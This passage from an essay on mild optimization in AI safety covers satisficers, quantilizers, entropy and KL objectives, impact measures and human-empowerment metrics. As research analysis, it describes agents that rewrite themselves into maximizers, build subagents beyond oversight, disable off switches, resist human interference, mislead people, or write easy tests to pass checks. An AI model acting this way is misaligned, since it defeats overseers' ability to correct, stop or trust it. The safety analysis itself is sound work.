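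Sometimes a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. In an example from a commenter called BruceyB, a satisficer on a game show needs an expected 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so its expected total is 8.5, which is below the threshold. If it becomes a maximizer before the toss, it will refuse the 9 after a win and get 10, which raises its expected total to 9.

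The problem arises because this satisficer decides one step at a time. An agent that commits to a whole policy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting anything. If the threshold were 8.75, it would have to refuse only half the time. Choosing a maximum-entropy policy at the start therefore avoids the problem, although here only the maximizer's policy meets a threshold of 9.

Other commenters asked why a satisficer that already expected to meet its threshold would change. Armstrong replied that a satisficer content with its current state would never get anything done, so it must sometimes fall short of its threshold and need to act. Becoming a maximizer is then one acceptable action. This shows that satisficers may become maximizers, which is a weaker claim than the one in the essay's title.

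One commenter thought a satisficer would more likely build a separate maximizer to gather resources. The maximizer might then continue unsupervised after the satisficer had what it needed.

### Approving other ways of choosing

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent "reflectively consistent" if it would approve of a successor that makes decisions the way it does, and "reflectively stable" if it would approve only of such successors. In *Reflective stability*, he gives a satisficer as an example of an agent that is consistent but not stable. It will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer, since it expects the maximizer to meet the threshold. By contrast, an agent that cares only about paperclips will build only agents that care about paperclips.

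Arbital's *Other-izing* treats finding a stable alternative to maximizing and satisficing as an open problem. Even an agent that can't rewrite its whole program might add maximizing parts to itself or its surroundings. Many of its reasoning steps involve choosing from a ranked list, where taking the top item is as easy as taking a random good one.

Maximizers have the advantage of being stable when they modify themselves or build successors, which Armstrong calls "almost a theorem" in *Closest stable alternative preferences*. The exceptions include cases where others care about how the agent works internally. Stability can count against randomness, because a maximizer that happened to choose randomly between a good action and a slightly worse one would have a reason to rewrite itself to always choose the good one.

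In *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, Diffractor proposes having the agent plan for the worst errors in its utility function, which gives it a reason to keep randomizing however capable it becomes. One commenter noted that such an agent has an incentive to stop people from bringing the world into unfamiliar states if it judges whole histories of the world by their worst case. It generally doesn't have this incentive if it judges only its own policy.

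Yudkowsky thinks a quantilizer does better than a satisficer because it is less likely to build a maximizer or rewrite itself into one. If the base distribution γ builds a maximizer once in a million runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. Arbital calls this incremental progress. It isn't full reflective stability, because the quantilizer can still occasionally build a maximizer.

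### Random actions and a machine that isn't random

A maximum-entropy agent has some protection against rewriting itself into a deterministic maximizer. If it counts the entropy of its future choices, the rewrite would reduce that entropy to zero. But the choices of a separate machine aren't the agent's own actions, so they don't affect the agent's action entropy.

Suppose an agent has ten steps. At each step it can work, which scores 1 point, or do one of three other things, which score nothing. On the first step it can instead build a machine that will earn all 10 points, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent must score at least 9 points in total on average.

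Without the machine, the agent has to work 90% of the time, which limits its path entropy to 6.3 bits. If it builds the machine, it can choose freely among four actions at each of the other nine steps, which gives a path entropy of 18 bits. The policy with the most path entropy therefore builds the machine 85% of the time. Someone who watched only the agent's later actions would see perfectly random behavior while the machine ran at full capacity.

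Staying close to human behavior can prevent this. Suppose people build the machine once in 10,000 runs. In the other runs, strong performers work at 80% of the steps and weak performers at 25%. The quantilizers here rank whole runs, and each uses the largest q that meets the threshold.

| How the agent chooses | How often it builds the machine |
|---|---|
| Most path entropy | 85% |
| Least KL divergence from strong performers | 0.03% |
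| Quantilizer based on strong performers | 0.02% |
| Least KL divergence from weak performers | 69% |
| Quantilizer based on weak performers | 43% |

With strong performers as the base, the agent reaches 9 points by working slightly more often than they do. Weak performers score 9 or more through their own work only about once in 34,000 runs, so building the machine is more than three times as common as succeeding without it. With weak performers as the base, both methods therefore use the machine often, although γ almost never does. A designer who wants an agent to far outperform people is in the same situation as one who starts from weak performers.

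KL divergence also doesn't depend on how hard the machine optimizes. An agent that always builds the machine and otherwise copies people has a divergence of 9.2 nats, whether the machine sorts invoices or takes over a power grid.

The base distribution helps only if building a dangerous optimizer is unlikely under it. Programmers regularly write software that searches for the best answer, and managers often delegate work. Each step towards building a maximizer might be ordinary, so the agent would have to measure its divergence over the whole course of action. Even then, γ might not separate a harmless scheduling program from one that optimizes much too hard.

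One could instead count the optimization that the agent's creations do. Yudkowsky suggests that a mild agent could build another agent as long as the new one was equally mild. But it is hard to say what counts as an agent. Arbital points out that even a thermostat forces part of the world into a chosen state. A ban on anything that does so would rule out most useful machines.

Armstrong warns in *Tackling the subagent problem* that if a definition is imperfect, the agent may build something that falls just outside it. For example, a designer might require that the agent's influence disappear if the agent stopped. The agent could then build powerful helpers that undo their work if anyone destroys the agent. This would meet the requirement while leaving the agent with as much influence as before.

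### Modest goals can still conflict with human ones

One critic of SatisfIA's approach argues that conflicting goals are the main danger and maximization is a side issue. An AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips might expect people to shut it down once they learn of its goal. The most reliable way to get the paperclips could then be to prevent people from interfering.

How far this applies depends on how reliably the agent has to succeed. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time if it lets people interfere, and always succeeds if it stops them. It never has to resist if the threshold is 90%, but it has to resist at least 80% of the time if the threshold is 99%. A threshold can therefore lead to conflict even when the goal is small, and a secondary objective can't prevent this if every acceptable policy involves resisting people.

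Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a severe problem, and says the approach may be necessary for safety but wouldn't be enough by itself. Heitzig thinks an AI system gets its goals from the tasks people give it, so its conflicts with people are ultimately conflicts between people. In this view, the system should refuse a task such as making a trillion paperclips, because it would probably interfere with what others want. Heitzig suggests that something like a human jury might have to approve each plan for the most powerful systems. Heitzig expects such a jury to reject almost any goal that involves maximizing, so SatisfIA studies how to meet the goals that would remain.

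This answer assumes that the system pursues the task it receives. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewarding an agent during training doesn't ensure that it will keep seeking that reward in new situations. A jury that reviewed only tasks would miss a goal the agent had picked up in training, but one that reviewed plans might catch it if its members could tell what the plans would do.

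## Which other secondary objectives can safely be pushed to the limit?

No proposed secondary objective is safe in every respect when an agent maximizes it. Objectives that depend on the state of the world, such as having low impact or giving people more power, give the agent reasons to rearrange the world. Several designers of such objectives therefore recommend optimizing them only mildly, but someone still has to choose how strongly to optimize.

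### Four tests

Suppose the car-painting agent has to use as little paint as possible while meeting its threshold. Four questions help to predict how it will behave if it takes this secondary objective to the extreme:

1. **What would the agent do without the threshold?** It would leave the car alone, which is harmless.
2. **Can the agent exploit a small error in the measure?** If its meter misses paint from borrowed cans, it will borrow paint.
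3. **Can the agent score better by changing the world?** It could get someone else to paint the car, so that it uses no paint itself.
4. **Does the guarantee survive many steps?** A limit of one can per job doesn't limit the total, because a thousand jobs may use a thousand cans.

### Aiming for a target

SatisfIA's agents aim for a target range instead of a maximum, which leaves them free to consider safety when choosing among actions. Hitting a target isn't safe by itself, though. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate could get the right average temperature by choosing randomly between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithm instead works towards the target one step at a time.

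For example, a household wants its agent to bring home 2.5 apples on average. The market sells packs of three, and the agent can buy one or two packs. It always reaches the market if it walks, but public transport gets it there in time only two thirds of the time. It can also stay at home. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It calculates the lowest and highest average number of apples that each action allows. Walking allows 3 to 6, public transport 2 to 4, and staying at home 0.
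2. It gives each action its own target, as close to 2.5 as that action allows. These are 3, 2.5 and 0.
3. It picks one action with a target of at most 2.5 and one with a target of at least 2.5.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average 2.5. If it picked walking and staying at home, it walks five times out of six.
5. It passes the target on to the next situation. If it took public transport, 2.5 was a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so its target at the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys one pack three times out of four and otherwise two.

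The average matches the target whichever pair the agent picks in step 3, so a designer can add safety criteria to that choice. With a target range, the agent does the same calculation for both ends. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* extends the method to several measures at once, such as buying ten oranges or apples for at most one euro each. With d measures, the agent picks d + 2 candidate actions. One of them can be any action, and the agent gives that one as much probability as the target allows.

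### Fourteen apples in a week

It is surprisingly hard to write a safety criterion that does what it is meant to do. The project's researchers show this with an agent that must have fourteen apples within a week and can harvest or eat at most six a day. The moderate plan is to harvest two a day. They try two criteria for avoiding extreme actions, and then the sum of both:

| What the agent minimizes each day | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
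|---|---|
| Distance between its target and the middle of the range it can still reach | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Size of that day's harvest | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of the squares of both | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more by day 7 |

The first criterion is meant to keep the agent out of situations where only an extreme effort would reach the target. If the agent harvests a apples on the first day, its final total can range from a − 36 to a + 36, with a midpoint of a. The value of a closest to the target of 14 is 6, so the agent starts by harvesting as much as it can.

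The second criterion makes the agent put off work. It can harvest nothing for four days and still reach fourteen, but then it has to work almost as hard as possible for the rest of the week. Adding the criteria together still leads to an extreme first day.

All three fail because they evaluate only the next step. Minimizing the sum of the squared harvests over the whole week would give two apples a day and a sum of 28, compared with 76 for each of the first two plans. But that criterion is easy to find here only because the right answer is obvious.

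*Non-maximizing policies* suggests more farsighted criteria, including the variance of the total and the KL divergence from a default policy. The agent can combine several of them into a weighted sum. As with the disordering potential, the paper recommends soft weighting instead of full minimization.

The researchers argue that any list of criteria will probably omit something, so the combined measure would be one more misspecified objective. Minimizing it strictly would bring back the problem the project is trying to avoid. They also think a randomly chosen adequate action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way, although this depends on harmful actions being rare.

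### Low impact

Impact measures are meant to quantify how much an agent changes the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein describe an AI that maximizes u − μR, where u is its task utility, R is its impact and μ is a weight. They cap u but not R, so that no gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact. The corresponding secondary objective is to minimize R while meeting a performance threshold.

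An impact measure needs a baseline, which is the state of the world to compare with, and a way to measure distance from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder it has become for the agent to reach other states:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all N states x. R(s, x) is between 0 and 1 and is higher the sooner the agent can get from s to x. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

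Krakovna and colleagues tried several impact measures in small gridworlds. Each design in the table led to the unwanted behavior in at least some versions:

| Task | Unwanted behavior | Design that led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a goal near a conveyor belt that is carrying sushi to a diner | Takes the sushi off the belt, so the diner can't eat it | Comparing the world with its starting state |
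| Take a vase off a belt before it breaks | Collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt | Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted |
| Push a box out of the way | Pushes it into a corner, where it stays forever | Asking only whether the agent can return to the baseline, so all irreversible changes count equally |
| Reach a goal before being switched off | Disables the off switch | Penalizing lost abilities but not gained ones, compared with never acting |

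Relative reachability avoided the first three behaviors when the researchers compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. But they chose the penalty weights that gave the best true performance, which a designer normally couldn't observe.

The off switch is one reason that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalize gains as well as losses. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes each action a by

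Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do on goal i after taking action a. An agent that expects people to switch it off would greatly increase these values by disabling the switch, so the method penalizes doing that.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. In these gridworlds, five random goals were enough to discourage side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that in larger environments based on the Game of Life, one random goal was enough for the agent to do its task while avoiding many side effects.

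Putting too much weight on the penalty stops the agent from doing its task. In the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, which reduces every Qᵢ to zero. The scaled penalty for this is λ, the penalty weight, so if λ is above 1 the agent never reaches the goal. A performance threshold would prevent this. If the agent had to reach the goal at least 90% of the time, it would reach it exactly 90% of the time.

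Low impact does only moderately well on the four tests. Without a threshold, the agent would do nothing. That is safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The crash is also a poor baseline for measuring impact, because the agent is then not penalized for smaller harms that the crash would have caused anyway.

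Small errors in the measure matter a lot. For example, a simple version of attainable utility preservation looks only one step ahead. If the agent disables the off switch one step before anyone could have used it, the penalty can be 1 when it should be about 250. An agent with this version did disable the switch. Comparing longer futures makes the penalty much larger, but requires a good model of the environment.

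The agent can also gain by changing the world, as when it put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to clean up. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing it.

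Over many steps, small actions can have large effects that nobody cares about, such as changes in the weather. An agent that predicts better will notice more of these effects, so every action will seem high-impact. Lindner and colleagues warn that a strict penalty would then stop the agent from acting, while a weak one might allow real harm. A performance threshold would make the agent act, but the impact measure would do little to help it choose the safest way to act. *Low impact agency* (2023) concludes that even defining low impact involves many unsolved problems.

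### Limiting the agent's own power

A designer could instead minimize the agent's power. One measure of power is *empowerment*, the most information that the agent's actions could carry about what happens next. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to minimize empowerment, but object that the result depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions.

Penalizing only changes in empowerment doesn't solve the problem. Krakovna and colleagues note that if the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same, even though someone would go without lunch.

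Without a threshold, an agent that minimizes its own power would probably disable itself. This is often harmless, but not if the agent is running a ventilator or if it breaks useful equipment in the process. With a threshold, the agent could keep its own power low by handing the job to a powerful machine. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a thesis on impact penalties and power-seeking, states that it offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

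### Low variance

If a policy only has to score above a threshold, minimizing variance can lead back to maximization, even though reliability seems like a modest requirement.

In the car example, the score is 1 if a car is pink and 0 otherwise. If the probability of success is p, the variance is p(1 − p). A policy that builds the factory half the time succeeds 95% of the time and has a variance of 0.0475. Always building the factory has a variance of zero, so an agent that minimizes variance always builds it. Where no plan is certain to succeed, the agent will keep looking for one that is slightly more certain, as the agent with a capped utility does.

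Low variance works better with an exact target than with a threshold. In the four-action example, always doing good work and always using the exploit both have zero variance and an average above 1.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer good work. If the average must equal 1.5, the agent minimizes variance by splitting its time evenly between decent and good work and never using the exploit.

The agent could still reduce variance by controlling whatever it can't predict, including people. *Non-maximizing policies* shows how to calculate the variance of a whole task step by step, which avoids the mistakes of the one-step criteria. But the agent can also use this calculation to work out how much more reliable its total would be if nobody could interfere.

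### Low resource use

Minimizing resource use does well on the first test, since without a threshold the agent would usually do nothing. Resource use is also easy to add up over many steps. But the agent has no reason to limit its use of resources the designer doesn't count. An agent that minimizes its electricity bill might use a neighbor's socket, and one that minimizes its computing time might make people do the calculations.

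Minimizing effort has a similar problem, because building a maximizer may take less effort than doing the work. Arbital points out that even a sufficiently intelligent person who wanted to avoid work might eventually build an artificial general intelligence to do it.

### More power for people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a more ambitious objective, which is to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. The agent doesn't try to learn anyone's actual goals. It considers a wide range of possible ones and estimates the probability V(g) that a person could achieve each goal g. The person's power, in bits, is

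W = log₂ Σ V(g)².

Someone who can choose between two guaranteed outcomes has 1 bit of power, and someone with eight such options has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count more than gambles.

The measure also accounts for people's mistakes. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other particular option. The agent would then offer about 19 options, because with a longer menu the person would pick the wrong one too often. An agent that maximizes empowerment would instead offer as many as possible.

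To avoid concentrating power, the agent tries to keep the sum of 2^(−W) over all people small. This protects the people with the least power. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can justify taking away the other's last choice.

This protection can fail with three people. If each has 1 bit, the sum is 1.5. If the agent takes away one person's only choice but gives the other two eight options each, the sum falls to 1.25, so the agent counts this as an improvement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes the protection adjustable. At a setting of 3, for example, a person's last choice is safe unless at least eight others would benefit.

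In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small gridworld where a locked door kept a simulated person from reaching a goal. The robot didn't know which goal the person had. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can lead to helpful behavior, but the test is far too simple to show what a capable agent would do.

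Heitzig and Potham expect some good habits, such as asking for confirmation before doing something irreversible. They also predict several less welcome ones:

- **It will usually disable a button that destroys it**, because people would permanently lose its help. It will usually leave a pause button working, but not if it expects people to use the button too often or considers its help too valuable. The more helpful the agent is, the harder it may therefore be to stop.
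- **It may mislead people about one another.** For example, if fishing crews would keep to a quota only if they thought the others were doing so, the agent might tell each crew that the others were.
- **It may gain more power than the people it helps.** If it does research and shares its findings, it may be the only one able to understand some of them.

These effects follow from the objective itself, without any error in the measure. They occur only when they increase human power as the objective defines it, and Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether they are undesirable. But many people would probably object to an AI that refused, for their own good, to be switched off.

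An error in the measure could do more damage. The agent calculates people's power from its own model of the world and of human behavior, so an overly optimistic model could lead it to count options that people lack. Heitzig and Potham use soft maximization because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, which full maximization might sacrifice. They also call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system fail.

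Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, show that maximizing empowerment can disempower someone the measure leaves out. They trained assistants to maximize one user's empowerment in small gridworlds that also contained a bystander. Depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of the layouts. In one case, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

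An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal made the bystander worse off in 49% to 96% of layouts, so maximizing empowerment wasn't the more harmful objective. Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where the original objective had reduced it, and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned less reward.

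A more cautious approach is to set a lower limit on human power. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that it never fall below its starting level, which would give the agent no reason to keep rearranging the world once it met the limit. But they warn that every policy might violate this requirement, since people can lose power for reasons the agent can't control.

### How mildly should an agent be mild?

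To address the problems with low impact, Yudkowsky proposes that the agent also minimize its impact mildly. It would get the impact fairly low and then stop looking for improvements, which would make it less likely to exploit a flaw in the impact measure. Yudkowsky would still like a measure that stays safe however hard the agent optimizes it, but thinks designers should assume that the measure has a flaw and make the rest of the system safe despite it.

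In this view, a safe agent needs mildness, low impact and a small, achievable goal. Mildness alone isn't enough, because the agent may happen on an easy plan that fills galaxies with pink cars.

This raises the original problem again, because many policies may score at least τ and have an impact below some limit. If the designer uses a third objective to choose among them, they have to decide how hard the agent should pursue that one, and so on.

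Choosing softly, as SatisfIA's agents do, stops the regress in one way. It amounts to minimizing impact plus a KL penalty for departing from a base distribution. The agent is still optimizing, but its objective now depends partly on its own choice probabilities. Someone still has to choose β, which sets how strongly impact counts.

One way to choose the softness, suggested by SatisfIA's researchers, is to fix the odds between the most and least favored actions. If the safest action is 100 times as likely as the most dangerous one, an agent with one safest action and 19 equally dangerous ones takes a dangerous one 16% of the time. With 1,900 dangerous ones, it does so 95% of the time. So softness protects against errors in the safety measure, but it also makes the agent sometimes ignore the measure when it is right.

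Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy impact penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible if the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, which may not happen in a chaotic environment.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty weight of attainable utility preservation with one the system adjusts during operation, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This reduces the guesswork in choosing the weight. But someone still has to define what counts as a violation and decide how many are acceptable, and a low rate isn't reassuring if a single violation could be catastrophic.

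Yudkowsky would also like the mildness setting to stay the same when the agent modifies itself or builds other agents, but nobody has yet shown how to do this.

### Scoring the objectives

No objective passes all four tests. The table scores each one as if the agent pursued it to the limit. The scores for KL divergence and the largest ratio assume a base distribution of people who rarely cause harm.

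| Secondary objective | Harmless without the threshold? | Robust to small errors in the measure? | No gain from changing the world? | Reliable over many steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | No: harmful options are as likely as others | No: splitting one option into variants changes the policy | Yes: it depends only on the probabilities of the current choice | No: rare harms become likely over many random choices |
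| Path entropy | No: the agent almost never stops | No: it also depends on how the designer lists actions | No: more future options raise the score | No: longer tasks give more reason to keep going |
| KL divergence | Yes: the agent copies people | No: it can exploit an imitator's small mistakes | Partly: a machine can help if people rarely meet the threshold | Partly: it adds up, but a small total can hide a rare disaster |
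| Largest ratio | Yes: the agent copies people | Mostly: an error becomes at most 1/q times as likely | Partly: a machine can help here too | Partly: the cap must cover the whole course of action |
| Low impact | Partly: doing nothing can cause a crash | No: a poor baseline rewards undoing good work | Partly: the best baseline also discourages cleaning up | Partly: the measure can miss delayed effects |
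| Low power for the agent | Partly: it may disable itself at a bad time | No: the measure may miss power given to a helper | No: building a helper can lower the score | Partly: it requires predicting all future abilities |
| Low variance | No: a certain disaster is as good as a certain success | No: a reliable exploit looks ideal | No: controlling people makes results more certain | Partly: one-step versions can mislead |
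| Low resource use | Mostly: the agent usually does nothing | No: uncounted resources are free | No: others can do the work | Yes: total use is easy to add up |
| More power for people | No: it keeps rearranging the world | No: it can neglect anyone the model leaves out | No: changing the world is its purpose | Partly: it considers the future, but relies on its model |

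## What does mildness cost, and can it be trained?

Mildness sacrifices little performance when ordinary actions are good enough, but a lot when success requires rare or very precise actions. Developers can already get a form of mildness by drawing several outputs from a model and keeping the best. Nobody has yet shown how to train a capable model that aims only to meet a threshold.

### Google DeepMind's objection

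In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for making highly capable AI safe, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider satisficers and quantilizers as protection against harm that overseers fail to notice. The idea is that finding an exploit usually takes more optimization than finding the behavior the designer wanted. But they expect both designs to perform much worse than ordinary agents, because limiting optimization weakens planning and execution on every task, including those where stronger optimization would have been harmless. They doubt that either design is worth the loss in performance.

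This is a judgement, not a measurement, and they note that most designs of this kind remain untested in frontier AI systems. The loss depends on how much better the rare outputs are. If the value of a model's outputs follows a normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.1% average 3.37. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore achieves about half the gain of one with q = 0.001, but its cap on harm is 100 times as strict. That trade seems worthwhile for answering email, but probably not for a drug search in which one candidate in a thousand works.

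The objection also assumes that the proxy is roughly right. In the traffic simulation with self-driving cars, the agent without a penalty did far worse on the true reward than the penalized ones, so mildness improved performance there.

Shah and colleagues prefer limiting how far ahead an agent optimizes. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes code that must pass them. Ordinary training rewards it for writing easy tests. Under the method in *MONA* (2025), the agent's reward for writing the tests depends on whether an overseer thinks they look useful, not on whether its code later passes them. *MONA* also criticizes the alternatives, arguing that it is hard to say what counts as "good enough" for a quantilizer and that a policy's distance from a safe starting policy may have little to do with its risk.

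### Where randomness makes control harder

There are better measurements of how much entropy lowers performance in robot control. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) starts with a toy example. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state, where every action earns −1. In the good state, the agent picks another number, which earns 1 if it is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise.

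The best policy is to enter the good state and then act precisely. But acting precisely allows little entropy, while the bad state allows any action. If reward and entropy have equal weight, the ideal maximum-entropy policy enters the bad state about 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic, the maximum-entropy algorithm described earlier, learned to enter it almost every time.

A performance threshold would largely prevent this. If the average reward had to be at least 0.9, the maximum-entropy policy would enter the good state 95% of the time. The problem comes from the fixed weight, which lets the agent give up any amount of reward for entropy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any task with continuous actions, one can add states that leave the best policy unchanged but make the maximum-entropy policy the worst one available.

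They then compared soft actor-critic with PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus. Soft actor-critic did worse at driving a car along a track at high speed, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It could fly the quadrotor under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics. Once, when the car was about to leave the track and only a narrow range of steering and braking would have saved it, soft actor-critic steered further off course, towards states where many actions were about equally bad. It did better than PPO on three other tasks, including finding a way around a wall.

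To check that entropy was responsible, Zhang and colleagues made soft actor-critic ignore entropy wherever it greatly changed the estimated values of the actions. These are the average scores, where higher is better:

| Version of soft actor-critic | Car | Quadrotor | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed entropy weight | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| Automatically tuned weight | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
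| Ignores entropy where it misleads | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

Ignoring entropy in those situations cut the car's penalties by 38% and the quadrotor's by 48%, though the car's scores varied so much between runs that some of its improvement may be luck. Tuning a single entropy weight for the whole task didn't reliably help, because the agent needs precision at some moments and can act more randomly at others.

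### Entropy and reasoning

Language models also lose entropy as they learn to reason. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds a regular relationship between a model's test score R and its action entropy H, averaged over tokens:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are fitted constants. The score therefore has a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when it has no entropy left. A model that kept H nats of entropy would score a(exp(H) − 1) below the ceiling.

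Cui and colleagues saw this pattern in eleven models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains.

How much performance a model loses by keeping a given amount of randomness, which the formula describes, depends on the training method. Training tends to reinforce tokens that are both likely and successful, which concentrates probability on them even more. When Cui and colleagues limited the updates on the tokens that contributed most to this effect, average scores rose by 2.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% for one with 32 billion. Keeping some entropy helped these models keep exploring. Developers still run into this loss of entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to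 0.070 in 250 steps, after which it stopped exploring.

Too much entropy also harms training, because random variation obscures the signal the model learns from (*Quantile Advantage Estimation*, 2025). In *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization Breaks The Exploration Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the right amount with a method that holds entropy near a chosen level. When entropy falls below that level, the algorithm samples extra answers at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and reinforces the correct answers. When entropy rises above it, the algorithm does the same at a lower temperature.

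They compared this with GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, on seven sets of mathematics problems:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, with no entropy control | 51.6 |
| Entropy held near 0.25 | 53.0 |
| Entropy held near 0.50 | 53.9 |
| Entropy held near 0.75 | 53.5 |
| Entropy held near 1.00 | 53.1 |

Every level of entropy did better than GRPO, but these results provide little evidence about how much acting randomly hurts performance. Entropy helped the models learn, but they were tested at a temperature of 0.1, where they nearly always chose their most likely token. A maximum-entropy policy used for safety would have to stay random while people were relying on it.

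### Leaving out the KL penalty

Developers have largely stopped using the KL penalty for this kind of training. Hugging Face's widely used training library, TRL, sets the penalty to zero by default for GRPO. The *TRL documentation* describes leaving it out as common practice, after several studies found that it wasn't essential.

Work from 2026 is more mixed. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses no penalty when training models to fix bugs or solve a number puzzle in code. When training them to write stories, it uses a penalty weight of 0.001, because Llama models didn't train stably without one. In the formula for the tilted policy, that weight corresponds to β = 1,000, which barely limits where the model ends up. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without a penalty, GRPO got worse during training when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task. But that paper's penalty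 measured distance from a recent copy of the same model, not from a trusted base.

In these examples, the penalty is meant to stabilize training. A penalty strong enough to keep a model close to human behavior would be a new burden that developers would have to accept for the sake of safety.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs drawn from γ, is a simple way to build something close to a quantilizer. It can only return an output x if x is among the n draws, so

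π(x) ≤ 1 − (1 − γ(x))ⁿ ≤ nγ(x).

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under γ, so it has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

In the four-action example, best-of-7 is enough to reach the threshold of 1.5, with an average of 1.52. It uses the exploit 0.07% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the tilted policy. A quantilizer with q = 1/7 would average more under the same cap, 1.71, because best-of-7 sometimes draws seven mediocre actions. But best-of-n needs no training and no knowledge of γ's probabilities.

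The system needs many draws when good outputs are rare. If one output in 1,000 is good enough, it needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. If one in a million is good enough, it needs about 3 million. The bound on harm loosens at the same rate, so a harder task requires more computing and has a weaker safety guarantee. Taking many draws can also lower true performance, as it did in the experiments on overoptimization.

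Better base models reduce both costs if they keep enough variety. Wang and colleagues gave models 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. The base model solved 80% of the problems at least once. Training with GRPO lowered this to 73%, while training with controlled entropy raised it to 83%.

Developers might want to train a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs so that it needs only one draw. If it imitated them perfectly, one round of training could make an output at most n times as likely, and each further round would multiply that cap by n. After three rounds with n = 10, some outputs could be up to 1,000 times as likely as they were originally. A real model would imitate imperfectly, so the cap would no longer be guaranteed to hold exactly.

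The method suits a system that writes answers, because nobody has to act on the rejected ones. An agent that sends emails or moves money can't carry out 3,000 plans and keep the best. It would need a good simulation of the results, or a way to judge plans before acting.

### Teaching an agent to aim for a target

SatisfIA's researchers have tried to build the limit into the learning process. They adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns to estimate the total reward each action will lead to. A standard agent then picks the action with the highest estimate, but theirs randomizes among actions so that the expected total equals a chosen target, or "aspiration".

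The simplest version aims, at every step, for a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest to the highest estimate, so λ = 1 means maximizing. But λ did not reliably predict how much reward the agent earned. When the agent only chose among slot machines, its reward rose in proportion to λ. In a small task where actions affected what came next, it earned 20λ², so aiming halfway earned only a quarter of the maximum.

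Other versions start with a target for total reward and update it after each step. One subtracts the reward received so far, which fails when an agent overshoots by luck and has no way to lose reward. For example, if the target is 10 and the agent is equally likely to end on 15 or 10, it averages 12.5. Another rescales the target to fit what is still possible, as SatisfIA's planning algorithm does.

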